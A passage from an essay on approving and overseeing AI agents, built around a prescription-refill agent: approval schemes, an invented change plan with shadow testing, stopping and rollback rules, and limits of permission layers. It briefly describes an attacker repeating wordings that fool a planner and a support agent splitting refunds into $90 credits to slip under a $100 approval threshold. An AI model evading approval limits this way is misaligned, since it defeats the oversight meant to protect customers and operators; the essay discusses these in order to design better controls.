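Suppose the refill agent proposes 1,000 plans, of which 20 break the policy. The checker catches all 20 but also fails to certify 30 good ones. The share certified is 1 − 0.02 − 0.03 + 0 = 0.95, so 950 plans run. The wrong lisinopril renewal can be one of the 950, because the policy permits it. Even if the policy and checker stay the same, a new planner may also change *g* and *m*, and therefore how many requests are left for the pharmacists.

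The certificate for that renewal could identify the patient, the planner's version and the policy in force, and prove that the prescription was current and the number of tablets matched the dose. An investigator could later use it to reconstruct the decision. But it couldn't prove that the planner had detected the remark about swollen lips. A checker can require a claim to cite the sentence that supports it, but "no new symptoms" is a claim that the message mentions none, so there is no sentence to cite.

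Liu Yanglet and colleagues accept that harmful behaviour can be certified under a "harmful, incomplete, or mis-specified policy", and they present a framework, not a finished system. The Permissibility Machine is in effect a stricter permission layer with a memory and better records, and it has the same blind spot as an ordinary one. It fits payments well, because budgets and approvals cover much of what can go wrong. For refills, the best argument for it is that it makes failures easier to trace. If every certified fact was correct, the fault lay in the policy or in the planner's judgement.

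### The five schemes applied to the refill agent

| Scheme | What the approver approves | What triggers a review | Who decides | Which failure remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed part, any planner | The drug list, the rules, the checking code and the executor | A change to any of these | The approver once; after that, the pharmacy chooses planners | A new planner makes more wrong renewals that pass every rule |
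| Each planner version | One planner with its instructions and notes, plus the fixed part | Any new version, retraining or edited instruction | The approver, every time | The supplier changes the model under the same name, or the pharmacy keeps an outdated planner to avoid a review |
| Range of planners | The fixed part, the limits on planners and the admission test | A planner outside the limits, or a new use | The approver sets the test, and independent pharmacists grade it | A planner passes but misses a danger that the test left out |
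| Limited time | The whole system for a set period, with regular reports | The end of the period or a bad report | The regulator, which can end the approval early | Patients receive wrong renewals before anyone detects a problem |
| Each plan | The policy and the checker | Every proposal, and any change to the policy | The checker, with pharmacists for difficult cases | The checker certifies a renewal based on a misread message |

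Approving a range of planners suits the refill agent best. The agent does one job, pharmacists can usually agree on the right answer, and it receives enough requests to test a replacement planner between releases. The other schemes can fill some of the gaps. Fixed questions can cover the worst known dangers whichever planner is in use, and an expiry date makes the approver review a test that may be out of date.

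### A sample change plan

The plan below is invented. It assumes 1,000 requests a day, of which the present planner refers 100 and wrongly renews one.

1. The maker may install any planner that can only propose to renew, refuse or refer, and that fills in the existing fields. The maker must fix the planner's version, either by holding the weights or through a contract that requires notice of changes to weights, standing instructions, filters and numerical precision. The plan excludes planners that learn from patients between releases. It also excludes new uses, such as advice on painkillers.
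2. The candidate must catch all 300 test messages about swelling, and all 300 for each other severe danger on the approver's list.
3. The candidate then runs in shadow deployment on 23,500 live requests, with the pharmacy's own instructions and notes. Pharmacists who don't work for the maker read every case where it disagrees with the best planner approved so far. If *b* is the number of wrong renewals that only the candidate proposed, and *c* the number that only the approved planner proposed, the candidate passes if *b* − *c* + 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) is below 23.5. It must also refer between 8% and 12% of requests, so that it can't pass by referring everyone.
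4. The maker may test three candidates a year and must report every result to the approver.
5. A successful candidate handles 5% of requests for two weeks and then all of them. The planner it replaces stays in shadow deployment, and pharmacists keep reading the disagreements.
6. The maker stops the new planner after one confirmed renewal that overlooked a listed severe danger. Once the new planner handles all requests, the maker also stops it if, in any 16-day block, it makes at least 11 more wrong renewals than the old planner would have made.
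7. The old planner takes over within an hour, and the maker rehearses the switch every month. If no approved planner is available, the permission layer sends every request to a pharmacist. The maker runs the stopped planner's renewals through the old planner, and pharmacists review the disagreements and contact any patients at risk.
8. The approval ends after two years. A new drug, action or purpose needs a separate approval before then.

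The 23.5 in the third clause is 0.1% of 23,500, so the formula sets a non-inferiority margin of 0.1 percentage points. The formula gives about 14 when *b* = 20 and *c* = 18, so the candidate passes, and about 28 when *b* = 30 and *c* = 15, so it fails. A planner just as good as the approved one would pass at least nine times in ten, and one that doubled the rate of wrong renewals would pass about one time in 40. If the maker tried three planners with that doubled rate in a year, the chance that at least one passed would be about 7%, so the plan limits attempts.

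Assuming, as before, that the planners disagree on 2% of requests and pharmacists judge those cases correctly, the 16-day rule would catch a doubling about four times in five and cause at most roughly one false alarm a year. The weakest part of the plan is the comparison with the best earlier planner, because a supplier may have retired that planner, leaving the maker with only its recorded answers to old requests. A service as small as Doctronic's couldn't meet the third clause alone, so it would have to pool its cases with other services or keep a doctor's review for much longer.

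### Does the medical experience carry over to other agents?

The plan is adapted from medical devices, and it works as well as it does because the refill agent, like a device, has a stated use. Its maker therefore knows which cases to test, and the pharmacy could run 23,500 recent requests through a new planner and expect next month's to be similar. An office assistant that answers email, edits contracts and books travel has no defined set of cases to test. Its next task may be unlike anything it has done before, and two competent people may disagree about whether it did the task well.

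Most patients also aren't trying to trick the software. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent as dangerous when it reads text from outsiders, has access to private data, and can act on other systems. An error rate measured on ordinary requests is of little use for such an agent, because an attacker can look for a wording that fools the planner and send it repeatedly. A new planner may resist that wording but be fooled by another, so a good record against past attacks is also weak evidence. For this kind of agent, the approver should assume that an attacker controls the planner and judge the permissions by the worst actions they allow.

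The human part of the medical system is harder to copy. Shajari points out that organisations can trust employees with broad authority partly because supervision, professional duties and the fear of losing a job or a reputation restrain them. Software has no career to lose, so the penalties have to fall on a person or company. The Doctronic agreement weakens one of these penalties, because the state's licensing division will not enforce certain professional conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms. Patients can still sue the company, which must report harmful outcomes it learns of and can lose the agreement if it neglects its duties.

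A contract can therefore recreate some of what device law provides, but only if someone has the power to insist on those terms. A company that assembles an agent from a rented model, free software and its own instructions often has no outside approver, so its own managers decide whether a new planner is good enough, usually after they have already promised someone the savings. Liu Yanglet and colleagues require the checker to be separate from the component that proposes the plan. The same principle applies to people, so the team that wants the new planner shouldn't be the one that approves it.

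One reply is that narrow permissions can limit what a general model is used for. Legion's chatbot, for example, can't diagnose, start a treatment, change a dose or switch drugs, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* explains. It may renew only listed drugs, and only for stable patients who have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. It refers cases with signs of mania, suicidal thoughts or pregnancy to a clinician. An approver can therefore test the underlying model on a fairly well-defined group of people and decisions, whatever else the model can do.

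The reply holds only if the permitted actions are limited. Zhou distinguishes tools with a bounded range of inputs and results, such as a file reader, from tools like a command line, which can run any program. An approver who sees "may run code" in a list of permissions learns almost nothing about what the agent will do. A coding agent with that permission has open-ended uses even if it has no other tools.

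The permission must also cover an action's effect, not just its name. Tallam describes a support agent that needs a person's approval for refunds above a certain amount. If the limit is $100, the agent could give a customer six credits of $90 and pay out $540 without asking anyone. Tallam proposes requiring approval for any action that hands over value, whichever tool the agent uses. A program can check the effect of payments by adding up what the customer received. Effects are much harder to control when an agent writes to people, because the permission layer can limit whom the agent writes to but not what they will believe.

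Finally, restricting what an agent may do doesn't establish the right answers to test it against. Pharmacists can agree on most refills, and accountants on most invoices, but a company whose agent only ranks job applicants might have no agreed ranking to compare its output with. In that case, a change plan could specify admissible planners, a stopping rule and a rollback, but not what a new planner had to get right.
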